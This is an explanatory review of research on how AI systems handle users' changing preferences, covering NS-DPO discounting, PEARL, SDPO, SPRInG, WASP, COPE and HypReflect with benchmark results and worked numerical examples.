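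| Chose an acceptable reply | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| The same, corrected for guessing | 80.6% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| Wrote an acceptable reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Wrote a reply that mainly acted on the remembered preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

The study's main result is that when a preference is uncertain or revised, models score 35 to 46 percentage points lower at writing a reply than at choosing one. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a model that guesses will choose an acceptable reply half the time. The second row of the table corrects for this by assuming that a model either knows an acceptable reply or guesses, so a score of p means it knows one in a fraction 2p − 1 of cases. After this correction, the drop is about 28 points for uncertain preferences and 19 for revised ones, and there is no drop for established preferences.

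Written replies are also harder to score because they often combine approaches, and the judges count only the dominant one. If an assistant suggests a savoury dish and then asks whether the user would prefer something sweet these days, the judges may decide that it mainly acted on the old preference, even though many users would be happy with that reply.

Even so, the models tend to act on what they remember. This was the most common approach in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and type of preference. This tendency partly explains the high score for established preferences, where acting on the preference is the only acceptable approach. The best model, GPT-5.4, wrote acceptable replies for 62% of uncertain preferences and 68% of revised ones.

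The models can write the other kinds of reply. When Dey and colleagues specified which approach to take, the models followed it 95% of the time. But they don't choose these replies without being told to, and better prompts did little to change this. Giving them a structured and correct history of the user's preferences had almost no effect. Worked examples raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4, because the models became more cautious with all users.

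Researchers used the internal activity of four smaller open models to classify a user's preference as established, uncertain or revised. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They could also predict from this activity which approach the reply would take. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the signal for the preference's status made no significant difference to the replies. The models seem to contain information that a preference has become doubtful, but it doesn't seem to affect their replies.

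Dey and colleagues therefore trained these four models to connect the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded good replies, raised the share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. They then added a reward based on the approach predicted from the model's internal activity during the first eight tokens of a reply, by which point the model has settled on one. The closer the predicted approach was to what the annotators had preferred in that situation, the higher the reward. This raised the share to 65.5%. The improvement held for simulated users who were not in the training data, but it is not yet known whether it holds for real users, whose preferences don't change according to a script.

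## How fast should a system forget old feedback?

When a user's new feedback contradicts her old feedback, a system has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose Ruth has compared 200 pairs of answers since January, and the system estimates from her choices how often she picks the longer answer. If her preference hasn't changed, all 200 comparisons help, because her slips and the quirks of particular pairs tend to average out. For a share near one half, the standard error (the typical chance error) is 0.035 with 200 comparisons and 0.11 with 20. But if she changed her mind in June, the comparisons from before then pull the estimate towards her old preference, and a larger number of them pulls it further.

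### Discounting by age

One compromise is to keep every comparison but give it less weight as it gets older. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adds this weighting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method. Ordinary DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the original model.

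Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies each comparison's part of the training loss by γ, a number below one, raised to the power of the comparison's age:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,\text{age}_i}\,\log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer in comparison $i$ and away from the rejected one. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from 14 steps ago counts about half as much as the newest one, and one from 90 steps ago counts about 1% as much.

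Suppose Ruth makes one comparison per step and switches to long answers after choosing short ones 200 times. Without discounting, she needs 200 new choices to balance the old ones. With γ at 0.95, 14 new choices are enough to outweigh them.

Discounting old comparisons makes the estimate less precise. With γ = 0.95, 200 discounted comparisons give only as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. For a long history, this effective number approaches (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

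| γ | New comparisons needed to match 200 old ones | Effective number of comparisons before the change | Standard error for a share near one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 200 | 200 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 152 | 0.041 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 | 0.080 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 19 | 0.115 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 9 | 0.167 |

If Ruth's preferences never change, a γ of 0.95 wastes about 80% of the information in her feedback. With that γ, a user who picks long answers exactly half the time could easily appear to pick them 42% or 58% of the time.

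### What the guarantee assumes

Son and colleagues prove a limit on how badly NS-DPO can perform when preferences drift. They represent the preferences at each step as a list of d numbers, and assume a known limit, B, on the total distance these numbers move over the whole period. The movement can happen in one jump or in many small moves. If a preference changes and then changes back, both changes count towards B.

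The proof concerns regret, which is the average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. With n comparisons, the regret is at most proportional to

$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard results for preferences that never change need only four times as many. Four times as much drift doubles the limit.

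The guarantee is useful only if the drift tapers off. If preferences keep changing at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the limit rises as more data arrives. The proof also covers only simplified policies that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. The γ it uses depends on B, which nobody knows for a real user.

### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, using preference changes they had created themselves. In one test, they gradually shifted the preferences in survey answers about global issues from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 steps. With γ at 0.95, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the choices at the end of the shift, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt did not meaningfully improve ordinary DPO.

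In another test, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81 out of 100, and the two models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the comparisons. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when there was no switch or when the disagreement was 70% or less, but it led by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch was late and the disagreement was higher. It led because it gives newer comparisons more weight. After a switch at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons have the new labels, but with γ at 0.95 they make up about 65% of the total weight.

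In the last test, the labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, and the researchers calculated γ from the step where this happened. For a switch at step 80, their formula gives about 0.77, which reduces every comparison from before the switch to less than 1% of the newest one's weight. With a real user, the time of the change would be unknown.

These datasets were also far larger than one person's feedback. The first two each had 10,000 comparisons over 100 steps, so a γ of 0.95 left the equivalent of nearly 4,000 comparisons. Son and colleagues designed the method for feedback that a developer has already collected over a long period, and they train the policy once, before people use it. Repeating this training for every user would risk catastrophic forgetting.

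### Why one forgetting rate isn't enough

Discounting old ratings made predictions worse in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009), which modelled over 100 million film ratings by about half a million Netflix customers. Predictions improved as the discounting became milder and were best with none, even though customers' tastes changed over the six years of data. Koren explains that many old preferences still held, and that old ratings also helped to show which films appeal to the same people. The second reason matters less for a method that learns from one user alone, but the first still applies.

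Koren instead let each customer's tastes and average rating vary over time within the model. An old rating then counted as evidence of what the customer liked when she gave it, and the model could still use whatever had stayed the same.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also found both lasting and fading preferences. In data from a million real engagement events, users kept returning to 77% of the preferences and were losing interest in 13%. These preferences were mostly interests in topics, which may fade for ordinary reasons, such as when a user stops planning a cruise because it is over. Still, a single γ forgets feedback about both groups at the same rate.

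By June, Ruth has changed her mind about length but still needs answers without tables. If she last rejected a table 60 comparisons ago, a γ of 0.95 gives that choice less than 5% of the weight of a new one. If she then chose an answer with a table by mistake, that one choice would outweigh 20 rejections of that age.

### How PEARL forgets selectively

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a method meant to make a system less certain only where its predictions have begun to fail. The method leaves the language models unchanged. A small network predicts how a user will rate each of several candidate answers, and the system shows her one of them. She rates only that answer, so a system that always shows the answer with the highest predicted rating may never detect that she now prefers another kind.

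PEARL builds on the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives uncertain answers a bonus:

$$\text{score}_k = \mu_k + \alpha\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating of answer $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a short answer has a predicted rating of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.02, while a long one has 0.65 and 0.10. With α at 1, the scores are 0.72 and 0.75, so the system shows the long answer and learns how the user rates it.

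The network describes each combination of user and answer with 128 features. In the standard method, every rating reduces the uncertainty for combinations with similar features, and nothing raises it again. After many ratings the bonus almost disappears, and it stays small even if the user starts giving low ratings to answers that the network predicts she will like.

PEARL changes this. For each request, it goes through these steps:

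1. It calculates $\mu_k + 4\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_k$ for each candidate, where ε is a running average of its recent prediction errors for this user. It shows the answer with the highest score.
2. It receives a rating and reduces the uncertainty in the direction of that answer's features, as the standard method does.
3. If the error was larger than ε, and ε is above 0.05, it adds uncertainty back in the same direction, in proportion to the square of the error. A cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data arrived.
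4. It updates ε, giving the latest error a weight of 70% and the old average 30%.

Adding uncertainty makes the system more likely to try different answers, but it doesn't correct the predictions, which change when the network next retrains. Retraining happens after every 1,000 interactions and uses at most the 2,000 most recent interactions from all users, so this part of PEARL still forgets feedback by age.

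Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who changes how much detail she wants in answers but not how formal she wants them. Ordinary discounting would make the system less certain about both. They estimate that if a change affects 5 of the 128 directions, discounting all 128 adds about 25 times as much total uncertainty as adding uncertainty only to those 5.

### What selective forgetting gained

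They tested PEARL on the ratings that people gave in PRISM. To simulate a change, they inverted all the ratings of some users, so that a user's favourite answer became her least favourite. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, when half of the users changed:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Resetting all uncertainty when average errors are high | 0.621 |
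| PEARL without adding uncertainty back | 0.616 |
| Always showing the answer with the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Discounting in all directions, with γ at 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| Never updating the predictions | 0.541 |

When users' preferences stayed the same, PEARL did about as well as always showing the answer with the highest prediction. It scored 0.681 against 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance. PEARL also takes little compute to run, since its network has only about 100,000 parameters.

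However, these scores come after ten passes through the same interactions. The researchers reused the interactions because the filtered dataset has only about three per user, but real users don't repeat the same conversation ten times. After a single pass with half of the users changed, PEARL was only 0.4 points (on a 100-point scale) ahead of always showing the answer with the highest prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. With a quarter changed, it was 1.3 points behind, and with three-quarters changed, it was 4.7 points ahead.

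Selective forgetting also added very little when the ratings changed gradually over three passes. PEARL finished at 0.641, compared with 0.639 for the version that doesn't add uncertainty back. In the sudden-change test, adding uncertainty back after every rating, not just after unusually large errors, scored 0.637, so most of the benefit there doesn't seem to depend on detecting failed predictions.

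Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also argue that different preferences become outdated at different rates. PRISM's participants had said how much they cared about eight qualities. After the inversion, prediction errors were larger for people who cared more about helpfulness (a correlation of 0.18), fluency (0.15) and factuality (0.13), but there was no such correlation for creativity. The correlation for safety was strongest on the third pass and that for helpfulness on the fourth, while the correlation for diversity had faded by the seventh.

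These correlations are small, and the experiment inverted all of a user's ratings at once. The differences may show which preferences the network had learned and how quickly it relearned them, rather than which ones people tend to change. The experiment doesn't include anyone like Ruth, who changes one preference and keeps another.

### Telling drift from noise

PEARL's running average of errors is itself discounted, with a γ of 0.3, so it effectively covers only about two observations. It can respond to a change after one interaction, but it responds just as quickly to a careless rating. The method restored uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, even though each user's preferences changed at most once in the main tests. Some of the errors that triggered this probably came from predictions that were still catching up, and others from noise.

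Immediate updating works if feedback is reliable. Liang and colleagues prove that a system that corrects itself at its first error after each change in preferences makes mistakes in proportion to the number of changes. They also show that a system that never uses feedback on its actions keeps making mistakes indefinitely. But they assume that the feedback after an error always identifies the right action, and people's choices are less consistent than that.

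Researchers who study human learning face the same problem. They use "volatility" for how much the thing being estimated changes and "stochasticity" for the noise in each observation. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* explains that a learner should respond more strongly to each new outcome when volatility is high and less strongly when noise is high.

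In a simple textbook model, a preference moves by a small random amount between comparisons, and the best γ satisfies

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{\gamma} = \frac{\text{variance of the drift per step}}{\text{variance of the noise}}$$

For a γ of 0.95, this ratio is 1 to 380. If Ruth picks long answers about half the time, choosing that γ means assuming that her chance of picking one typically moves by about 2.6 percentage points between comparisons. The faster a person's preferences change, the lower γ needs to be.

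Drift and noise both produce surprising choices, but drift makes neighbouring outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike. Suppose a user with fixed preferences slips on 10% of her choices. In 40 comparisons, she has about a 20% chance of making at least six slips, but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of making six in a row. Six surprising choices in a row are therefore much better evidence of a change in preferences than six scattered ones.

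*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* describes a learner that estimates both volatility (how quickly things change) and stochasticity (how noisy the feedback is), whereas earlier models mostly estimated one and treated the other as known. In simulations from *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a learner that can represent only change treats noise as change, so it updates faster when it should slow down. A learner that can represent only noise makes the opposite mistake. People also have difficulty with this. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants learned faster when volatility rose but didn't reliably slow down when noise increased.

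### Moods and changed situations

A run of surprising choices doesn't show how long a change will last. Two users might each choose short answers 200 times and then long ones 14 times. One has changed her mind for good, while the other is on holiday and has more time to read. Their records are identical, so any discount rule gives both the same estimate, although they will want different answers next month. To tell them apart, the system needs to see what they choose later, or ask them. Ziems and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in distinguishing someone briefly exploring a hobby from an expert with a settled way of working.

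The feedback can also change for reasons unrelated to taste. In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars. A system following one customer might have mistaken this general rise for a change in her taste. Koren also points out that people in a household may share an account, so an apparent change of taste can mean that someone else is watching.

A preference that depends on the situation causes a different problem. Suppose that after June, Ruth still wants short answers at lunchtime, when she reads alone, but long ones in the evening, when she reads to her father. If she makes one comparison at each time of day, a system with γ at 0.95 will estimate that she prefers long answers between 49% and 51% of the time. It may settle on medium-length answers, which suit neither occasion. A lower γ makes the estimate follow her latest choice more closely, so at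 lunchtime it leans towards what she wanted the evening before. If the system also records whether she is reading aloud, it can learn two stable preferences without having to forget either one.

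## How can a model's weights learn a user's new preferences without losing the old ones?

In June, a system that stores Ruth's preferences in a model's weights has to start giving longer answers without bringing back the tables. Training only on her latest choices could make the model lose her earlier preferences, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### Penalising change

A common remedy gives training two goals. The model should fit the new feedback, and it should also stay close to an earlier version that behaved well:

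$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,D(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new feedback, D measures how far the weights θ have moved from their old values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), D is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, each multiplied by an estimate of how much the old behaviour depended on that weight. Training then mostly changes weights that mattered little to the old behaviour.

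Suppose the new feedback alone would move one weight, θ, from 0 to 1. The error on the new feedback is (θ − 1)², and the penalty for moving the weight is cθ². Their sum is smallest at θ = 1/(1 + c). If c is 1, the weight moves halfway, and if c is 9, it moves only a tenth of the way.

This penalty protects an outdated preference as firmly as a current one. Ruth has chosen short answers for months, so a lot of her data depends on the weights that control answer length. The penalty will probably be strongest on those weights, which are the ones that now need to change. If she has rarely shown her dislike of tables, the penalty protects that preference only weakly.

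Other penalties compare the new model's answers, rather than its weights, with those of an earlier model, as RLHF does when it keeps the policy close to its starting point. If the earlier model is the original one, the penalty protects general abilities but discourages everything the user has taught the system. Using last week's model instead protects what she taught it, including preferences she has since changed. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, has the same problem, because replaying Ruth's choices from January would teach the model to write short answers again.

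A penalty on change therefore can't determine which old preferences to keep. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as the user's messages or what a system has learned from other users.

### Learning from the user's next message

In ordinary chats, people rarely compare or rate answers, but they do reply to them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a method that trains directly on those replies. It relies on models often being able to correct themselves after reading a complaint.

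After the model has answered a prompt x with a text y, the user sends another message, o. The system adds o to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance. It then recalculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the i-th token, $y_{<i}$ is the answer before it, and π is the probability the model gives. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

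In one example, a user asks whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and she complains that she asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the model originally gave "water" a probability of 40% at that point in the answer, but would give it 2% after reading the complaint. The advantage of "water" is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3, so training makes the unwanted explanation less likely. If the probability of "YES" rose from 60% to 90%, its advantage would be about +0.4. The user doesn't have to rate anything, and the system doesn't have to write a new answer.

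SDPO has no separate penalty for forgetting. It trains the model towards how it would have behaved if it had also seen the user's next message, so an unrelated message should change little. When a simulated user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout. But a relevant complaint changes weights that also serve other purposes, so the model could still lose old preferences.

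The experiments used simulated users. In the first, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the results. The trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. Each update used a batch of 16 interactions, so 50 interactions amount to only about three updates. The model trained with SDPO matched and sometimes beat the original model when the original was given a full description of the user in its prompt.

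In the second experiment, the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly reversed what it had learned.

The third experiment trained Qwen3-8B on three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each and a wider range of prompts. The user disliked emojis, empty praise such as "Good question", and heavy formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and judged the answers, because smaller models had become unreliable in those roles. Qwen3-8B kept its gains on the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

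These preferences are an easy case because they are compatible, as the researchers acknowledge. All three require the model to leave something out, and a model that had learned to write short, plain text would satisfy them all. Training on the third might even help with the first two. In Ruth's case in June, only one of her two preferences has reversed. This puts her between the second and third experiments, since one reversed the whole profile and the other reversed nothing.

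The win rates also measure only style. The judge was told to ignore factual errors, so the personalisation tests can't show whether the model became less accurate. A separate experiment measured general abilities after training on about 14,000 real conversations from many users. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all the main benchmarks, including a rise from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. Qwen3-4B improved at following instructions but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. These results may not hold for a model trained for a single user, because pooled feedback from many people may do less damage than hundreds of messages from one person with strong tastes.

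The researchers also warn that SDPO can't tell harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Choosing what to train on

*SPRInG* keeps a separate adapter for each user and trains it on only part of the new data. It divides the user's history into periods. When a new period's texts arrive, it gives each one a drift score:

$$S = \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{adapted}}} + \log p_{\text{base}}$$

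Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original model assigns to what the user wrote, and $p_{\text{adapted}}$ is the probability it assigns with her current adapter. Both logarithms are per-token averages. The first term is high when the adapter makes the text harder to predict, which may mean that the user has changed. The second term is meant to filter out garbled text, which is hard for any model to predict.

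Suppose the original model gives two reviews the same average log-probability, −2.0. The adapter raises the first to −1.5, which gives it a score of −2.5, and lowers the second to −2.3, which gives it a score of −1.7. SPRInG trains the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores, so the second review is more likely to be chosen.

Next, SPRInG scores those texts again with the updated adapter and stores up to 50 that still score highly, including some from earlier periods. When the user makes a request, it looks for up to two relevant stored texts. If it finds any, it predicts each next token once with them in the prompt and once without, then averages the two sets of probabilities. This lets it use details the adapter hasn't learned.

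*SPRInG* used real data from 100 researchers, each with more than 500 abstracts, and 100 Amazon customers, each with more than 300 reviews. It split each person's history into five periods and measured how much the first differed from the last, using random variation within the same person's history as a baseline. In the abstracts, the shift was 7.1 times the baseline for overall meaning and 2.8 times for style. In the reviews, it was 4.1 times for meaning, 4.3 for style, 2.2 for sentiment and 2.7 for ratings.

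The differences between the first and last periods were also larger than those between the first and second, as expected from gradual drift. But the researchers don't claim that every difference is a change of preference. A scientist who moves into a new field will use different words even if her taste in prose stays the same. Someone with more than 500 papers also probably didn't write every abstract herself, so some changes in style may come from new co-authors.

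They then compared methods on the newest texts in each period, using Gemma-3-4B for all of them. The scores below are ROUGE-1 scores averaged over four periods. ROUGE-1 measures how much the words in the model's text overlap with those in the person's own text.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Adapter trained on all data so far | 0.300 | 0.309 |
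| O-LoRA, which keeps new changes separate from old ones | 0.309 | 0.304 |
| EWC applied to the adapter | 0.331 | 0.312 |
| CAMA, which replays selected old examples | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| SPRInG's adapter without retrieval | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| SPRInG | 0.350 | 0.326 |

SPRInG came first in both tasks, and its lead over CAMA was statistically clear. However, its adapter alone did worse than EWC and CAMA on abstracts and about the same on reviews. Its lead therefore comes from retrieving old texts when it answers, which the other training methods in the table don't do. The results don't show that choosing data by drift score protects the weights better than a penalty or replay.

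Training on less data helped with abstracts. The adapter scored 0.324 when trained on the 30% of texts that SPRInG chose, 0.312 on a random 30%, and 0.300 on all the texts. On reviews, the three scores were within 0.004 of each other.

The score probably doesn't work by detecting drift. Removing the first term, so that SPRInG chose the texts the original model found easiest to predict, changed the results by at most 0.001. Removing the second term made just as little difference. The two terms tend to favour the same texts, so the adapter may benefit simply from training on fewer, more ordinary examples.

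Some methods' scores fell more than others' over time. On abstracts, EWC fell from 0.337 in the first test period to 0.323 in the fourth, and the adapter trained on all the data fell from 0.319 to 0.282. O-LoRA dropped almost to the original model's level after one period, while SPRInG and CAMA stayed steady. These scores measure whether an adapter remains useful for new texts, but a preference that didn't come up in those texts could be lost without changing the scores.

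The researchers also simulated a sudden change by giving a user's adapter someone else's abstracts for two periods, then returning to the original user's. SPRInG scored 0.346 after the return, compared with 0.349 without the interruption. By then it had already trained on new abstracts from the original user, so the result shows that it can recover, but not that it kept what it had learned about them before the interruption. The small difference may also mean that the adapter learned mostly how to write abstracts in general.

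Each adapter takes 6.2 MB at 16-bit precision, and the stored texts add about 0.3 MB. Predicting every token twice made generation about 1.65 times slower on abstracts. Doing so only when the model was unsure reduced this to 1.15 times, with slightly lower scores. The limitations the researchers list include this delay, mistaking temporary noise for drift, and the difficulty of managing adapters for a growing number of users.

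### Generating an adapter without training it

SPRInG still has to train an adapter for every user in every period. *WASP* avoids this with a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs the adapter's weights. The system keeps a compact state for each user, a fixed-size set of numbers that the hypernetwork can turn into that user's adapter.

When new interactions arrive, the system first combines her previous state, $Z_{t-1}$, with a default state, $Z^{(0)}$, that is the same for everyone:

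$$(1-\Lambda)\,Z^{(0)} + \Lambda\,Z_{t-1}$$

The gate Λ controls how much of each part of the old state remains. A value near 1 keeps almost all of a part, while a value near 0 returns it to the default. This resembles discounting old feedback, except that different parts of the state can fade at different rates. The hypernetwork then processes the new interactions, revises the combined state and produces a new adapter in a single pass.

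WASP also waits for evidence that an update is needed. For each batch of interactions, it calculates how much worse the personalised model predicts the user's text than the unpersonalised one, and adjusts this to a common scale. It adds these values to a running total that can't fall below zero. With values of 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the total would be 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. It updates the model when the total reaches a threshold, which is 0.25 in most of the experiments. Good predictions can cancel out earlier bad ones, so one odd text is less likely to trigger an update.

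The hypernetwork learns how to balance old and new evidence, so nobody has to set the balance by hand. Developers train it on many other people's histories, adjusting it so that the adapter it produces after each batch predicts what the person writes next. It can therefore learn which kinds of evidence tend to stay useful. For product reviews, the histories came from nearly 55,000 Amazon customers.

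The computation needed for an update depends only on the amount of new text. For a history of 20,000 tokens, retraining a user's adapter from scratch took more than 100 times as much computation as an update. The state stays at 8.7 MB however long the history becomes. These figures exclude the initial training of the hypernetwork, which a developer must do before serving anyone.

The *WASP* researchers tested the method on 200 new users for each of two tasks, with histories in chronological order. These are the ROUGE-1 scores with Qwen2.5-7B:

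| Method | Amazon reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model with no personal information | 0.279 | 0.399 |
| Adapter retrained on the full history at each update | 0.326 | 0.392 |
| WASP, using only the first batch | 0.329 | 0.401 |
| WASP, updated as new batches arrive | 0.336 | 0.405 |

Continual updates raised scores by less than 0.01 in both tasks. On reviews, the first batch gave nearly nine-tenths of the total gain. SHINE, another hypernetwork that produced a fixed adapter, scored 0.335 on reviews, almost as high as the updated version of WASP. The advantage of updating WASP over using only the first batch generally grew with longer histories, so tests with short histories may understate the value of updating.

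WASP also has the most direct test of whether a model can revise one preference and keep another. It used film titles from MovieLens to create users who liked or disliked horror, comedy, romance and science fiction. A first batch of ratings established their tastes. A second batch reversed some of these tastes, confirmed others and didn't cover the rest. The model then had to predict whether each user would like films it hadn't seen that user rate.

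| Method | Confirmed | Reversed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 59.9% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
| Adapter retrained on the full history | 78.3% | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| WASP, using only the first batch | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| WASP, updated | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Only the updated version of WASP could both follow the reversed preferences and keep the ones that the second batch left out. Ruth's situation in June is similar, since she has reversed one preference and given no recent evidence about the other.

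However, these results are for a narrow task, and the hypernetwork was trained on 96,000 similar episodes. Every film came with its genre, every rating was a clear like or dislike, and the history contained only two batches. The hypernetwork could learn a single rule, which was to follow the latest rating for a genre and keep the old one if there was no new rating. In Ruth's case, nobody has labelled which of her choices are about length and which are about tables.

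Another test in the paper checks whether an adapter learns about a person or only about a task. The researchers gave WASP the right user's history, a stranger's history, or no history. Across ten tasks with fixed histories, the right history did at least as well as both alternatives in 58% of cases. The method therefore uses personal information, but in the other 42% of cases a stranger's history or no history worked better.

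The researchers acknowledge that they focused on preferences that show indirectly in people's writing, and that the film experiment is preliminary. They leave finding a few relevant remarks in a lot of unrelated conversation to future work. They tested only one type of adapter, in one size.

### Filling the gaps in feedback

Most users won't rate every answer, so *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the model predict the missing ratings and then trains it on those predictions. Each user has an embedding of ten "virtual tokens", lists of numbers that the system places before her prompt as if they were words. Training changes both these embeddings and the model, which all users share.

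Each update combines three kinds of training:

1. If the user left a comment, the system adjusts her embedding so that the model can predict the comment better. The shared model stays fixed.
2. If she gave a score, the system trains both the model and her embedding to predict it.
3. The system trains the shared model to write answers that earn high scores, while her embedding stays fixed. It uses her real score if there is one and the model's prediction if there isn't. A separate model checks whether the answer completes the task, and an incomplete answer earns nothing.

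COPE includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength β = 0.01. This should help preserve general abilities, but it doesn't protect what the system has since learned about its users, because the original model contained no information about them.

Cao and colleagues tested COPE on 256 simulated users from PersonaLens, a collection of detailed user profiles. Each user made 51 requests during training, covering 17 topics three times, and then one new request on each topic for the test. The simulator scored answers out of 10 against fixed criteria for that user's preferences. These are the average scores for Qwen3-1.7B, with incomplete answers counted as zero:

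| Method | Feedback on 25% of answers | Feedback on 75% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 3.57 | 3.69 |
| Written profile, with similar training | 4.45 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.74 |
| Written profile, similar training and retrieval | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| COPE with retrieval | 5.08 | 5.36 |

COPE nearly doubled the original model's score, even when users gave feedback on only a quarter of the answers. Most of this gain comes from training, since a written profile with similar training did almost as well. With feedback on 75% of answers, the written profile scored slightly higher on personalisation alone (4.83 against 4.78), but COPE scored higher overall because it completed more of the tasks. Retrieving past conversations helped COPE more than it helped the written profile.

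The predicted scores seem to matter a lot. With feedback on half the answers, training on real scores alone gave 3.36. When the model also learned to predict scores and trained on its predictions, the result rose to 4.57, and learning from written comments brought it to 4.69. The predictions were still far from perfect. When the model and the simulated user each had a preference between two answers, they preferred the same one 72.6% of the time.

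These predictions could make an outdated preference harder to change. If Ruth starts wanting long answers but gives no feedback, the model will still predict a high score for short ones and train itself to keep writing them. This would strengthen the old preference, whereas a method that learned only from real feedback would leave it unchanged.

Cao and colleagues tested COPE on two kinds of sudden preference change, keeping each user's embedding when the change came. When preferences changed within familiar topics, COPE's scores held steady or recovered quickly. When users moved to entirely new topics, its scores dropped at once and then rose rapidly. This shows that an embedding fitted to old preferences doesn't stop the model from learning new ones, but it doesn't show that the model still remembers the old ones.

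The main test gives slightly more evidence about remembering, because users returned to each topic after up to 16 training requests on other topics. COPE still did well, but none of the preferences had changed in the meantime. Cao and colleagues report that the trained model largely kept its general abilities.

The gains held for larger models, with Qwen3-8B rising from 3.60 to 5.49, and COPE still ranked first when a different model simulated the user. In a blind comparison of 204 pairs of answers, one human annotator consistently preferred COPE's answers to those from the trained model with a written profile. Cao and colleagues note that the users were simulated, that each conversation had only one request and answer, and that a test with more than 51 interactions per user would be useful.

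### Training with written hypotheses

The weights of a model trained with SDPO don't show which preferences it has learned. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection. In its method, HypReflect, the model also writes hypotheses about the user, which the system can revise, and gives each a confidence from 1 to 5. For Ruth, it might write "prefers short answers, 4" and "finds tables hard to use, 2".

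The system writes a separate set of hypotheses for each part of the user's history. It then compares several sets, merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and drops hypotheses that no longer have support. As the history grows, it replaces the oldest sets with a combined version to limit how much text it has to compare.

Training works much as it does in SDPO. The model predicts its answer with and without the user's next message, and the system moves the prediction made without the message towards the one made with it. Unlike in SDPO, the model reads the current hypotheses in both cases. Since it also reads them when it answers, a revised hypothesis could change the next answer before any further training. But the weights may also have learned the old preference, and could still bias the answer towards it.

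Hwang and colleagues used three sources of evidence: comments from simulated users with fixed writing preferences, personal details spread over several conversations, and simulated users' choices of flights. They tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. These are the ranges across the three models:

| Method | Writing preferences: wins against original model | Personal details: wins against original model | Flights: correct predictions |
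|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 40–42% |
| Self-distillation without hypotheses | 85–89% | 57–70% | 62–74% |
| HypReflect | 86–90% | 61–71% | 62–76% |
| HypReflect with written summaries | 88–92% | 62–72% | 65–75% |

The first column also supports the original SDPO results. Different researchers, using newer models, found that self-distillation alone won at least 84% of comparisons on average over 250 interactions.

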